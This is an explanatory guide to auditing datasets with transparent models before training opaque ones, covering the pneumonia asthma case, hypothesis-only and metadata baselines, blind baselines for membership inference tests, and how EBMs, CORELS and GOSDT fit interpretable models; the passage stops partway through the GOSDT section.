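# Auditing a Dataset with Transparent Models Before Training Opaque Ones

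## What the method is and the pneumonia study behind it

Auditing a dataset with a transparent model means training a readable model on the data before training an opaque one on it, and inspecting what the readable model has learned. An odd rule in the readable model may point to an error or accident in the data that the opaque model may also learn. The example behind the method is a 1990s study of pneumonia patients.

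Pneumonia patients at low risk can take antibiotics at home, while those at high risk need hospital care. In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, based at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, wanted a computer model to help doctors distinguish between the two groups. The team tried neural networks, logistic regression (which adds up weighted patient findings to reach a risk), sets of if-then rules and several other methods. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule learner produced a rule under which a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.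 A model that applied the rule to admissions could send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The neural networks were the most accurate models and a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team decided against using them on patients. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. That pattern alone would not have ruled the networks out, because the team knew of ways to repair a known fault in a network. They worried more about unknown faults. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned to send them home too. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

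### The accuracy figures and the original comparison

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network was much more accurate than logistic regression on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case (here, a patient who did badly) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures are correct, but they probably come from a different dataset than the one that produced the asthma rule.

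*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) made the original comparison, using records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Each record included 46 findings, one of which was asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they took the share of patients it rated safest, such as 30%, and calculated an error rate, the fraction of those patients who died. This measure was closer to the decision at hand than AUC, which they did not report. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, and no model differed reliably from logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues put the neural network's AUC on these records about 0.02 above that of logistic regression.

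The larger gap matches the results of a later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data from 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home. The models predicted death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an emergency such as respiratory failure that led to intensive care. On 686 test patients, the best network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. However, logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients instead of all 1,601 training patients, and the researchers thought the drop might come from how they selected its variables. The rule learner, a readable model, scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network.

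Caruana and colleagues say only that the asthma rule came from "one of the pneumonia datasets". For the rule learner, they cite Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995). That paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the data on 14,199 hospital patients. It lists asthma among the inputs, but neither it nor the 1997 comparison includes an asthma rule. The 35 rules in the 2005 study drew on 22 variables, none with a name that suggests asthma. The rule therefore most likely came from the older records, where the network's advantage was small. A reader who connects the 0.86 and 0.77 figures with the asthma rule will overestimate how much accuracy the team gave up to avoid that particular danger.

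### Whether the networks had learned the rule

In this account, the claim about the networks is an assumption. Caruana and colleagues wrote that, given the rule, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Two years later Caruana was slightly less confident, with "pretty sure" in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) and "probably" in the slides for the talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017). None of the three sources describes a test. The 1997 network took asthma as an input, so someone could have run each test patient through it twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the two predicted risks. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 2005 paper reports such a run.

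The explanation for the pattern is also less certain than the 2015 account suggests. In Caruana's retelling, the doctors at a project meeting said the rule was probably a true pattern. They thought asthmatic patients had probably gone straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care, and had probably sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. No account gives intensive care rates for patients with and without asthma.

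Still, the inference was reasonable. Logistic regression, which works quite differently from a set of rules, had learned the same pattern, and so did a transparent model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the older records for their 2015 paper. The network had asthma among its inputs and was at least as accurate, so it probably learned the pattern too, though the evidence doesn't prove it.

Caruana and colleagues made the same assumption in a footnote to the 2015 paper. The new transparent model showed predicted risk jumping at ages 67 and 86, and they commented, "We assume that similar jumps in predicted risk occur in other accurate models". They meant models such as boosted trees, large ensembles of small decision trees, in which nobody would notice the jumps. The footnote is attached to the discussion of the jump at 86, which they suspected might be a quirk of their own fitted model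 because the uncertainty at that age was larger. If it was a quirk, there is no particular reason to expect it in boosted trees.

The closest thing to a test came in 2018, when Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained new networks on the older pneumonia records and fitted readable models to the networks' outputs, as described in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. In one check, they gave a network blood oxygen and breathing rate only as ranges defined by clinical experts. They gave the readable model the original numbers, but its curves still showed the experts' ranges. So the technique could recover something that a network had learned from these records. However, the paper reports no result for asthma, and the networks were not those of the 1990s.

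### Opaque and transparent models, artifacts and shortcuts

An opaque model is one whose learned rule people cannot read directly, such as a neural network or a large ensemble of trees. The winning network of 2005 consisted of ten networks, each with 15,104 weights, whose outputs were averaged. A transparent model is one whose whole rule a person can read, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree, a logistic regression, or a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature to make a prediction. Transparency comes in degrees. Ambrosino and colleagues hoped for a model that a doctor could work out on paper, but the rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, and few doctors would read the longest one in full.

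An artifact is a pattern that comes from how people collected, coded or labelled the data and that should not guide a deployed model's predictions. The asthma pattern is an artifact for admission decisions because the records show only how patients fared after hospitals had treated them. Zero is a plainer source of artifacts in the same records, because it stands for both a normal reading and a reading the medical record never mentioned.

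An artifact is a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. The asthma pattern became a shortcut in the rule learner and in the first version of the logistic regression. The neural networks presumably relied on it too.

### Data surrogates and mimic models

A data surrogate is a transparent model fitted to the dataset's own labels, to show what a model can learn from the data. The rule learner served as one by accident. A mimic model is a transparent model fitted to an opaque model's outputs, to approximate what that model learned. Here x stands for a patient's findings, y for what happened to the patient, and F(x) for the opaque model's output. A data surrogate g is fitted so that g(x) comes close to y across the dataset, without using F. A mimic model m is fitted so that m(x) comes close to F(x), without using y, commonly by minimizing the average of (F(x) − m(x))².

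One can therefore fit a data surrogate before the opaque model exists, which is most of its appeal. But the surrogate is the same whatever opaque model comes afterwards, so it cannot show how those models differ. Tan and colleagues showed how large the differences can be by training a large and a small network on the same simulated data, generated from a known formula. The small network's typical error was more than three times the large one's (0.48 against 0.14). The mimic model's curves followed the formula closely for the large network but only roughly for the small one, so a single data surrogate could not have described both.

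A mimic model only approximates the opaque model. Fidelity measures how closely it reproduces the opaque model's outputs. This can differ from accuracy on the real labels, so a readable model that predicts deaths well may not describe the network well. Tan and colleagues trained a large network on the pneumonia records and compared their mimic model of it with a summary that averaged patient-by-patient explanations. The two predicted deaths about equally well, with AUCs of 0.822 and 0.823, but the mimic model reproduced the network's output more closely. Its typical error was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the summary, on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the predicted probability).

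### Three claims that need separate evidence

Auditors can easily confuse three claims: that a pattern is in the data, that the opaque model uses it, and that using it does harm. The pneumonia team had good evidence for one and plausible arguments for the other two.

A data surrogate and a count of the cases are usually enough to show that a pattern is in the data, preferably with a check on records that the surrogate did not train on. The main possibility to rule out is that the fitting procedure created the pattern. Caruana and colleagues suggested retraining on other samples of patients to see whether the jump in risk at age 86 persists. The evidence for the asthma pattern is stronger because it appeared in three different kinds of model.

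Evidence that the opaque model uses the pattern has to come from that model's behaviour. In Chicago, for example, the police department released data on a score that rates a person's chance of being involved in a shooting. The data included 16 features, and the department said the score used only eight of them. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted a mimic model to the score and a data surrogate to the real outcomes. The surrogate gave weight to the other eight features, including race and sex, while the mimic gave them none. An auditor with only the surrogate could have correctly reported that race helps predict the outcome in these data, but would have been wrong to add that the score relied on it. This case is easy to judge because the score's designers had left those features out. It is harder to judge a network that does receive asthma as an input.

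A mimic model's finding still needs a direct check. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, the 2018 mimic models suggested that a network's predictions rose with the number of months since a borrower last opened an account, although FICO expected them to fall. To check this, Tan and colleagues set that feature to a range of values in every record and ran the altered records through the network. The prediction rose for 70% of the records.

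Whether a pattern is harmful depends on how the prediction will be used, and the dataset itself is little help in judging that. Caruana pointed out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep the asthma pattern, since asthmatic patients who get their usual care do die less often. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not keep it, because admission is part of what kept those patients alive.

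Good results on test patients cannot settle the question either. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated that doctors following their network's advice would have treated 394 of the 686 test patients at home, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually treated 280 at home, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have fared the same at home. That assumption is in doubt for patients like the asthmatics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would resolve the doubt, but Cooper and colleagues had explained in 1997 that it would be unethical because some severely ill patients would be assigned to treatment at home. Evidence about harm therefore has to come largely from people who know how the records came about, who in this study were the doctors at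 the project meeting.

### The steps of an audit

1. Choose which inputs the transparent model will see, and in what form.
2. Fit the transparent model to the dataset's own labels.
3. Read it for patterns that look wrong, and ask people who know the data where each one comes from.
4. Train the opaque model and test whether it relies on the suspect patterns.
5. Decide whether that reliance would do harm in the intended use, and if so change the data, the model or the use.

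## Choosing what the transparent model sees

A data surrogate can reveal a pattern only in the features it receives. The pneumonia team's rule learner found the asthma rule because asthma was one of its inputs. If the hospitals had recorded asthma only in free text, a network trained on those notes could still have learned the pattern, but a rule learner limited to the coded columns would have missed it. How to choose the inputs depends on whether the data is tables, text or images.

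### Tables

For a table, an auditor should start with the columns exactly as the opaque model will receive them. If the preparation code replaces missing values with zeros or caps extreme values, the transparent model should train on the columns with those changes, since any artifact the code creates will reach the opaque model.

The auditor should then add columns that describe how the table came about, even if the opaque model will never receive them:

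- An indicator for each column with gaps, equal to 1 where the value is missing. Doctors often skip a test because the patient looks well, so a missing result can predict recovery. For the ambiguous zeros in the pneumonia records, someone would have had to build the indicator from the original charts.
- The collection site. If one hospital supplied most of the severe cases, anything peculiar to that hospital, such as the units its laboratory uses, will predict severity.
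- The date. Coding rules, equipment and treatments change over the years, and the share of positive labels may change with them.
- The row number and any record identifier. Someone may have built the table by pasting a file of positive cases above a file of negative ones, in which case the row number gives away the label.

An identifier can be worth including even if it seems meaningless, as one medical data competition showed. Entrants in the KDD Cup 2008 looked for breast cancers in mammography data from around 1,700 patients. Software had marked candidate regions in the images and described each with 117 numbers, according to an abstract posted by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. *Breast Cancer Identification*, by the winners Perlich, Melville and colleagues, lists "predictive information in the patient identifier" among the most important components of their solution. A patient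 number has no medical meaning, so its predictive power presumably came from the way the organizers put the data together. This is usually called leakage, which Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues define in *Leakage in data mining* as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. A clinic could not have counted on its new patients' numbers to follow the same pattern.

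An opaque model trained without the identifier or the site may still infer them from other columns. For example, a network might infer the hospital from how laboratory values are rounded. An auditor can check for this by training a small model to predict the site from the opaque model's columns. If the small model does no better than chance, those columns probably contain little information about the site.

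Fitting the surrogate both with and without the added columns also helps. A laboratory value that is only a proxy for the hospital may look medically important in the fit without them, but harmless once the site column is included, because the surrogate may attribute the effect to the site instead. Neither fit can establish what the opaque model will use, as the case of the Chicago police score showed.

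### Text and partial-input baselines

Text has no ready-made columns, so the auditor has to create them, most simply by counting words. The auditor also has to decide how much of each text to include. A partial-input baseline is a model trained to predict the label from a part of the input that should not be enough for the task. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps: choosing the part to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the cut examples, and testing it on the cut test set. A high score means that a model can solve the dataset, to some extent, in a way its designers did not intend.

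The best-known case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Because the correct label depends on both sentences, a classifier that is given only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

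Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tried this with fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% on test sentences from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on sentences from other genres. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35% on both. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network.

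Both teams then looked for the words responsible. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

One study added 100 to the raw counts so that very rare words would not top its list. Poliak and colleagues instead used the share of a word's appearances that carry a given label, p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word). In their SNLI list, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions.

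The words suggest that the workers took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they wrote that nobody was there or that the person was asleep. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog and "outdoors" for a beach. For neutral sentences, they added details such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason beginning with "because". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample entailment that workers saw was "There are animals outdoors." Length also predicted the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

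A high partial-input score does not always reveal an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six their model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of the six, built from judgments about the participants in an event, it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common label. That was higher than the best published result from models that used both sentences. But many of the dataset's hypotheses are claims like "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. The classifier may have learned ordinary facts about the world, so an auditor has to read the features that predict the label before calling them a fault. In another dataset, made by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, the clue was grammar. Of 50 sampled hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50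 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

These accuracies come from 2018 classifiers on corpora of that period, and current language models are far stronger than those classifiers. But the artifacts persist when language models, rather than online workers, write the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had three language models follow SNLI's instructions to write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Without the premise, Naive Bayes, a readable classifier that combines one score per word, correctly labelled between 80% and 92% of the machine-written hypotheses, compared with 64% of the human ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's (82%) than on human ones, so GPT-4's hypotheses contained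 similar artifacts in a stronger form. Generating training data with language models therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The original words also still turn up, with *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) listing "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top clues to contradiction for its hypothesis-only model.

For an audit, the baseline should be readable as well as accurate. Poliak and colleagues could tell from their network that the hypotheses gave away the label, but not how, so they had to count words separately. A simpler model need not be much less accurate, since Gururangan and colleagues got similar results from logistic regression on words and short strings of letters. For longer texts, an auditor can use a few surface features of each answer, perhaps six, or sparse autoencoder features, which are units extracted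 from a language model's internal activity that tend to respond to one recognizable concept.

A low score from a partial-input baseline is weaker evidence than a high one, because an artifact can depend on both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each pair of code words revealed the label but neither word did so alone, so a model with the full input could score perfectly while any partial-input baseline missed the artifact. They then found something similar in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the cases the first classifier got wrong. That noun was often useless to a human reader. "Camera", for instance, helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently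 because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. An auditor should therefore try several partial inputs, including some that keep a fragment of the part left out.

### Images and metadata baselines

With images, the auditor can leave out the pixels and use a metadata baseline, a transparent model that predicts the label from facts about how and where someone took the picture. For medical scans, these include the scanner model, the hospital and department, the time of day, the image dimensions, and the patient's age and sex.

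The auditor collects patient, scanner and hospital details from file headers and hospital records, leaving out anything that staff entered after the diagnosis, and fits a logistic regression or a small tree to the labels that the image model will learn. It is best to fit the patient details separately from the scanner and hospital details, because age may be a legitimate clue to disease but the scanner's serial number is not. If the scanner and hospital details alone reach an AUC of 0.80 and the image model later reaches 0.85, much of the image model's apparent skill could come from recognizing where the scan took place. That depends on whether the pixels reveal the scanner, which the auditor can check by training a second model to predict the scanner from the image. Researchers have used metadata in this way on X-rays of hip fractures.

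A closely related test for datasets that pair images with questions is to predict the answers without the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. For VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, they extracted features such as the type of question and the objects it mentions, then trained a random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees. A person cannot read the whole forest, but it ranks the features by importance. For questions about an object's size, the average size of that kind of object in the training questions accounted for 97% of the importance. Simple counts also showed that more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2", and that in CV-Bench, a similar benchmark, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that asked about them.

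The same study has some evidence that an opaque model learns these patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the gain was evidently available from the questions alone.

A model may also succeed without the image because of what it already knows. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level subjects, with no image. Training a smaller text-only model on some of MMMU's questions improved its score on the rest only slightly, and Brown and colleagues concluded that general knowledge explained most of the success without images on MMMU. To separate prior knowledge from what a model learns from a benchmark's questions, they compared the text-only model's scores before and after this kind of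 training. On VSI-Bench, the score rose by 17.9 points.

### Blind baselines for training-data tests

Partial-input baselines have had their largest recent effect on the question of whether a particular text was in the opaque model's training data. Researchers use membership inference tests to infer this from the model's behaviour, such as how confidently it predicts each word. They use these tests to look for copyrighted material or leaked exam questions. To measure how well a test works, they need some texts that the model trained on (members) and some that it did not (non-members).

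Many developers keep their training data secret, so researchers often assemble the two groups after training, treating older web pages as members of the training set and newer ones as non-members. A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to distinguish the groups without querying the language model. It is a data surrogate whose label is membership. If the groups differ only in membership, it should do no better than chance.

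*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tries blind baselines on eight published datasets. The baselines are a rule about the dates mentioned in a text, a classifier based on word counts, and a search for rare phrases that appear mostly in members. The table compares their results with those of the best published tests. "Caught at 5%" is the share of members a method identifies when it wrongly flags 5% of non-members.

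| Dataset | Measure | Best published test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Caught at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all papers against one month | Caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
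| Project Gutenberg | Caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of these differences are small enough to count as ties. For the Gutenberg books and the arXiv comparisons by month, Das and colleagues had to rebuild the data from the original descriptions, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same texts. Even a tie counts against the published tests, because they had access to the language model and the baselines did not.

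The clues were often trivial. WikiMIA's members came from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2022, and a rule based on the latest date in each text beat the best published test. For arXiv, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. The Gutenberg researchers had matched members and non-members by year of publication, but the groups still differed because the website had changed the format of the notice at the front of its books, including a link whose ending changed from ".htm" to ".html".

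Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used a random forest based on word counts and found the same problem. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years, and 0.94 on BookMIA, where word fragments such as "didn" and "wasn" reflected a change in formatting. They tried to repair the Gutenberg data by cutting the first and last tenth of every book, but the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the newer additions contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval". When they took members and non-members from a random split of the Pile, a public collection of training text, the AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.55 for all seven sources they checked.

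Cleaning can also create an artifact. Other researchers had removed non-members that shared many phrases with the training data. The strictest version of this filter left only unusual texts, and the word-count classifier then reached 0.86 on GitHub code, up from 0.51 on the random split.

When a blind baseline succeeds, the published tests' scores could reflect memory or clues such as dates and formatting, and the baseline alone does not show which. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence from models trained on sound recordings. They fitted three logistic regressions: one to metadata such as duration and file size, one to words, and one to acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. On LibriSpeech, a speech dataset, the metadata alone separated members from non-members perfectly, while the membership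 test had an AUC of 0.938 on one of the models. The test's scores also correlated with those of the acoustic baseline (r = 0.78), so both probably picked up much the same differences. On two datasets where the blind baselines were close to chance, the membership test was too, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52.

Newer studies start with groups that a blind baseline cannot separate. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that a partly trained language model had already processed with texts that came later in the same shuffled training order. Blind baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and none of the six tests did significantly better than chance on the Pythia models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. Its blind baseline averaged 0.50 and the best tests averaged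 0.68, with curated mathematics problems the easiest to detect. Deliberately mismatching the groups shifted the tests' AUCs by up to 0.42.

So models do retain some trace of their training data, but a smaller one than the early scores suggested. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using far more compute. They trained more than 4,000 language models on random subsets of the same dataset, so they could compare a model's behaviour on a text with that of models that had and had not trained on it. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

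A blind baseline can also be a second opaque model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a model of the same kind trained on entirely different data. Any "membership" this baseline appears to detect must come from differences between the datasets, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence of leaked training data.

### Judging a baseline's score

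Accuracy means little without the majority-class score, which is the accuracy from always giving the most common label. Poliak and colleagues' classifier scored 85.3% on a dataset about adding or removing adjectives, but the majority-class score was also 85.3%, so the classifier had found nothing. Its 69.0% on SNLI was double the majority-class score. Where a dataset mixes several kinds of question, the comparison should use the most common answer for each kind. On VSI-Bench, that method scored 34.0%, while Brown and colleagues' random forest scored 43.0%. AUC needs no such adjustment, since guessing gives the same score whatever the mix of labels.

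The next step is to find out how far chance alone could push the score. The auditor shuffles the labels so that they no longer belong to their examples, refits the baseline, records the score, and repeats this many times. If N is the number of shuffles and k the number that score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

estimates how often a dataset with no real pattern would do as well. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.001. The shuffled scores should centre on chance. If they come out well above it, the audit code itself is probably leaking labels into the features. Brown and colleagues suggest a quick check for this: change the labels of the held-out examples and confirm that none of their feature values change. Some of their own candidate features failed, because they looked up a statistic using the answer to the very question under test, and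 the researchers excluded them.

Finally, the auditor should split the data by source, so that no author, patient, hospital or scene appears in both the training and test portions. With a random split, a baseline can score well by recognizing individual sources. Das and colleagues' word-count classifier for BookMIA fell from an AUC of 0.914 to 0.803 when they kept each author's books on one side of the split. Some of its success had therefore come from cues such as characters' names, but it kept most of its ability to tell the two groups of books apart. Grouping VSI-Bench's questions by scene lowered the random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, still above the reference of 34.0%.

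Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, which matters most when the suspected shortcut is the data source itself. Suppose a metadata baseline predicts disease well on a random split but fails on hospitals it has not trained on. The pattern it learned will not help at a new hospital, but an image model could use the same pattern, and its score on a random split would then greatly overstate how well it works at new hospitals.

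## Choosing and fitting the transparent model

After settling the inputs, the auditor has to choose a kind of transparent model. Equally accurate models of the same table can show different patterns, and some kinds cannot show certain patterns at all. The main options are generalized additive models, which give every feature its own curve, and short rule lists or decision trees, which keep only the few conditions that reduce error the most.

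An invented dataset of 10,000 pneumonia patients helps to compare them. Of the 1,000 patients with asthma, 50 (5%) die. Of the other 9,000, 990 (11%) die.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability p. The value of feature j is xj, and its shape function fj is the curve that shows how the feature raises or lowers the prediction. The link function g sets the scale on which the model adds its terms, usually log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

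Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another would leave every prediction the same, so the fitting procedure centres each curve to average zero over the training data and puts the baseline in β0.

Suppose asthma is the only feature in the invented data. The log-odds of death are log(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 for asthmatic patients and log(0.11/0.89) = −2.091 for the others, a difference of about −0.85. β0 is the average over all patients, 0.1 × (−2.944) + 0.9 × (−2.091) = −2.176. Subtracting β0 from each group's log-odds leaves an asthma term of about −0.77 for asthmatic patients and +0.09 for the rest.

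The auditor should read the gap between the two values rather than either value alone. The +0.09 is small only because most patients belong to that group. The gap is −0.85, and e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, so the odds of death for asthmatic patients are about 43% of the odds for the others. In a model with more features, the gap would be the difference that remained after accounting for those features.

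A plain GAM applies the same asthma term at every age. To let the effect vary, the model needs terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

A person can still read a pair term, as a heat map with one feature on each axis.

### How an EBM fits its curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are built from many small decision trees. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of the standard software, describes a procedure that trains on one feature at a time in rotation:

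1. Sort each feature's values into bins and set every curve to zero.
2. Calculate each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the currently predicted probability.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals using one feature only. Multiply its output by a small learning rate and add the result to that feature's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals and move on to the next feature, returning to the first after the last.
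5. Stop when the error on held-out records no longer improves.

In the invented data, the model starts from the overall death rate of 10.4%. The average residual is 0.05 − 0.104 = −0.054 for asthmatic patients and +0.006 for the others. A common way to convert these to log-odds is to divide them by p(1 − p), here 0.093, which gives −0.58 and +0.06. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first tree moves the curve by only −0.0058 and +0.0006. After many rounds, the average residual in both groups approaches zero, and the centred curve settles near −0.77 for asthmatic patients and +0.09 for the others.

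The small steps matter most when features are correlated. In ordinary boosting, each tree can use any feature. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains that the first tree selects one of two correlated features almost arbitrarily and removes part of their shared signal from the residuals, which puts the other feature at a disadvantage in later trees. An EBM cycles through every feature before any of them has absorbed much of the signal, so correlated features tend to share the effect.

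*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that the curves are step functions because the trees can only split between bins. This is useful in an audit because a step function can jump at a single odd value that a smooth curve would hide.

The procedure fits the single-feature curves before adding any pair terms. It then ranks all possible pairs by how well they explain the residuals and keeps the top k, with k chosen by cross-validation. Caruana and colleagues had 46 features in their pneumonia model, which gave 1,035 possible pairs, and they kept 10. A fault that depended on one of the other 1,025 pairs would not have had its own heat map.

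Error bars come from refitting the model on resampled records. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times and drew what they called pseudo-error bars, one standard deviation on either side of each curve. They used the standard deviation rather than the smaller standard error of the mean because this kind of resampling underestimates the uncertainty of complex models. For the asthma gap in the invented data, the standard error is about √(1/50 + 1/950 + 1/990 + 1/8010) = 0.15, so the gap of −0.85 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same death rate but only 100 asthmatic patients, five of whom died, the standard error would be about 0.46, and the auditor could not be confident that the pattern was real.

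Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that refitting is slow and that its error bars have only a loose theoretical basis. They changed the boosting so that each round averages the trees instead of adding them up. The model then converges to a form of regression with a known error distribution, so they can compute a confidence interval for each curve. However, their guarantees assume a numerical outcome and true curves without sudden jumps. Refitting therefore remains a useful check when an auditor is looking for a spike at a placeholder value, which the guarantees don't cover.

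### Rule lists and how CORELS searches them

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. Each record receives the prediction of the first rule it satisfies, or a default prediction if it satisfies none. Most older algorithms build these lists greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at each step without revising earlier choices, so the user cannot tell whether a much better list exists.

The CORELS algorithm finds the best possible list for a given set of conditions and proves that it is the best. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define the best list as the one that minimizes

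R = error + λK

where the error is the share of training records that the list misclassifies, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty per rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the records.

CORELS starts from an empty list and adds one condition at a time. For each partial list, it adds up the errors the rules have already made and the penalty for those rules. Rules added later cannot undo these errors, so the sum is a lower bound on the score of every list that starts this way. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and a partial list of two rules has already misclassified 34% of the records. With a penalty of 0.02 for the two rules, its lower bound is 0.36, so CORELS discards it along with every list that begins with it. When several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order. The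 search ends when no candidates remain.

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had compiled to examine COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. They made about 122 conditions from 13 yes-or-no features, enough for 1.8 million lists of three rules. One optimal list predicts a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20, defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and defendants of any age with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new charge for everyone else. On problems of this size, CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves that it is optimal within about ten minutes.

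### Sparse trees and how GOSDT searches them

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, do the same for trees with an algorithm called GOSDT. It minimizes the loss plus λ for each leaf. Once a tree has split a set of records S on feature j, it can handle the two halves separately, so the best score for S is

R*(S) = min over j of [ R*(S where j is false) + R*(S where j is true) ]

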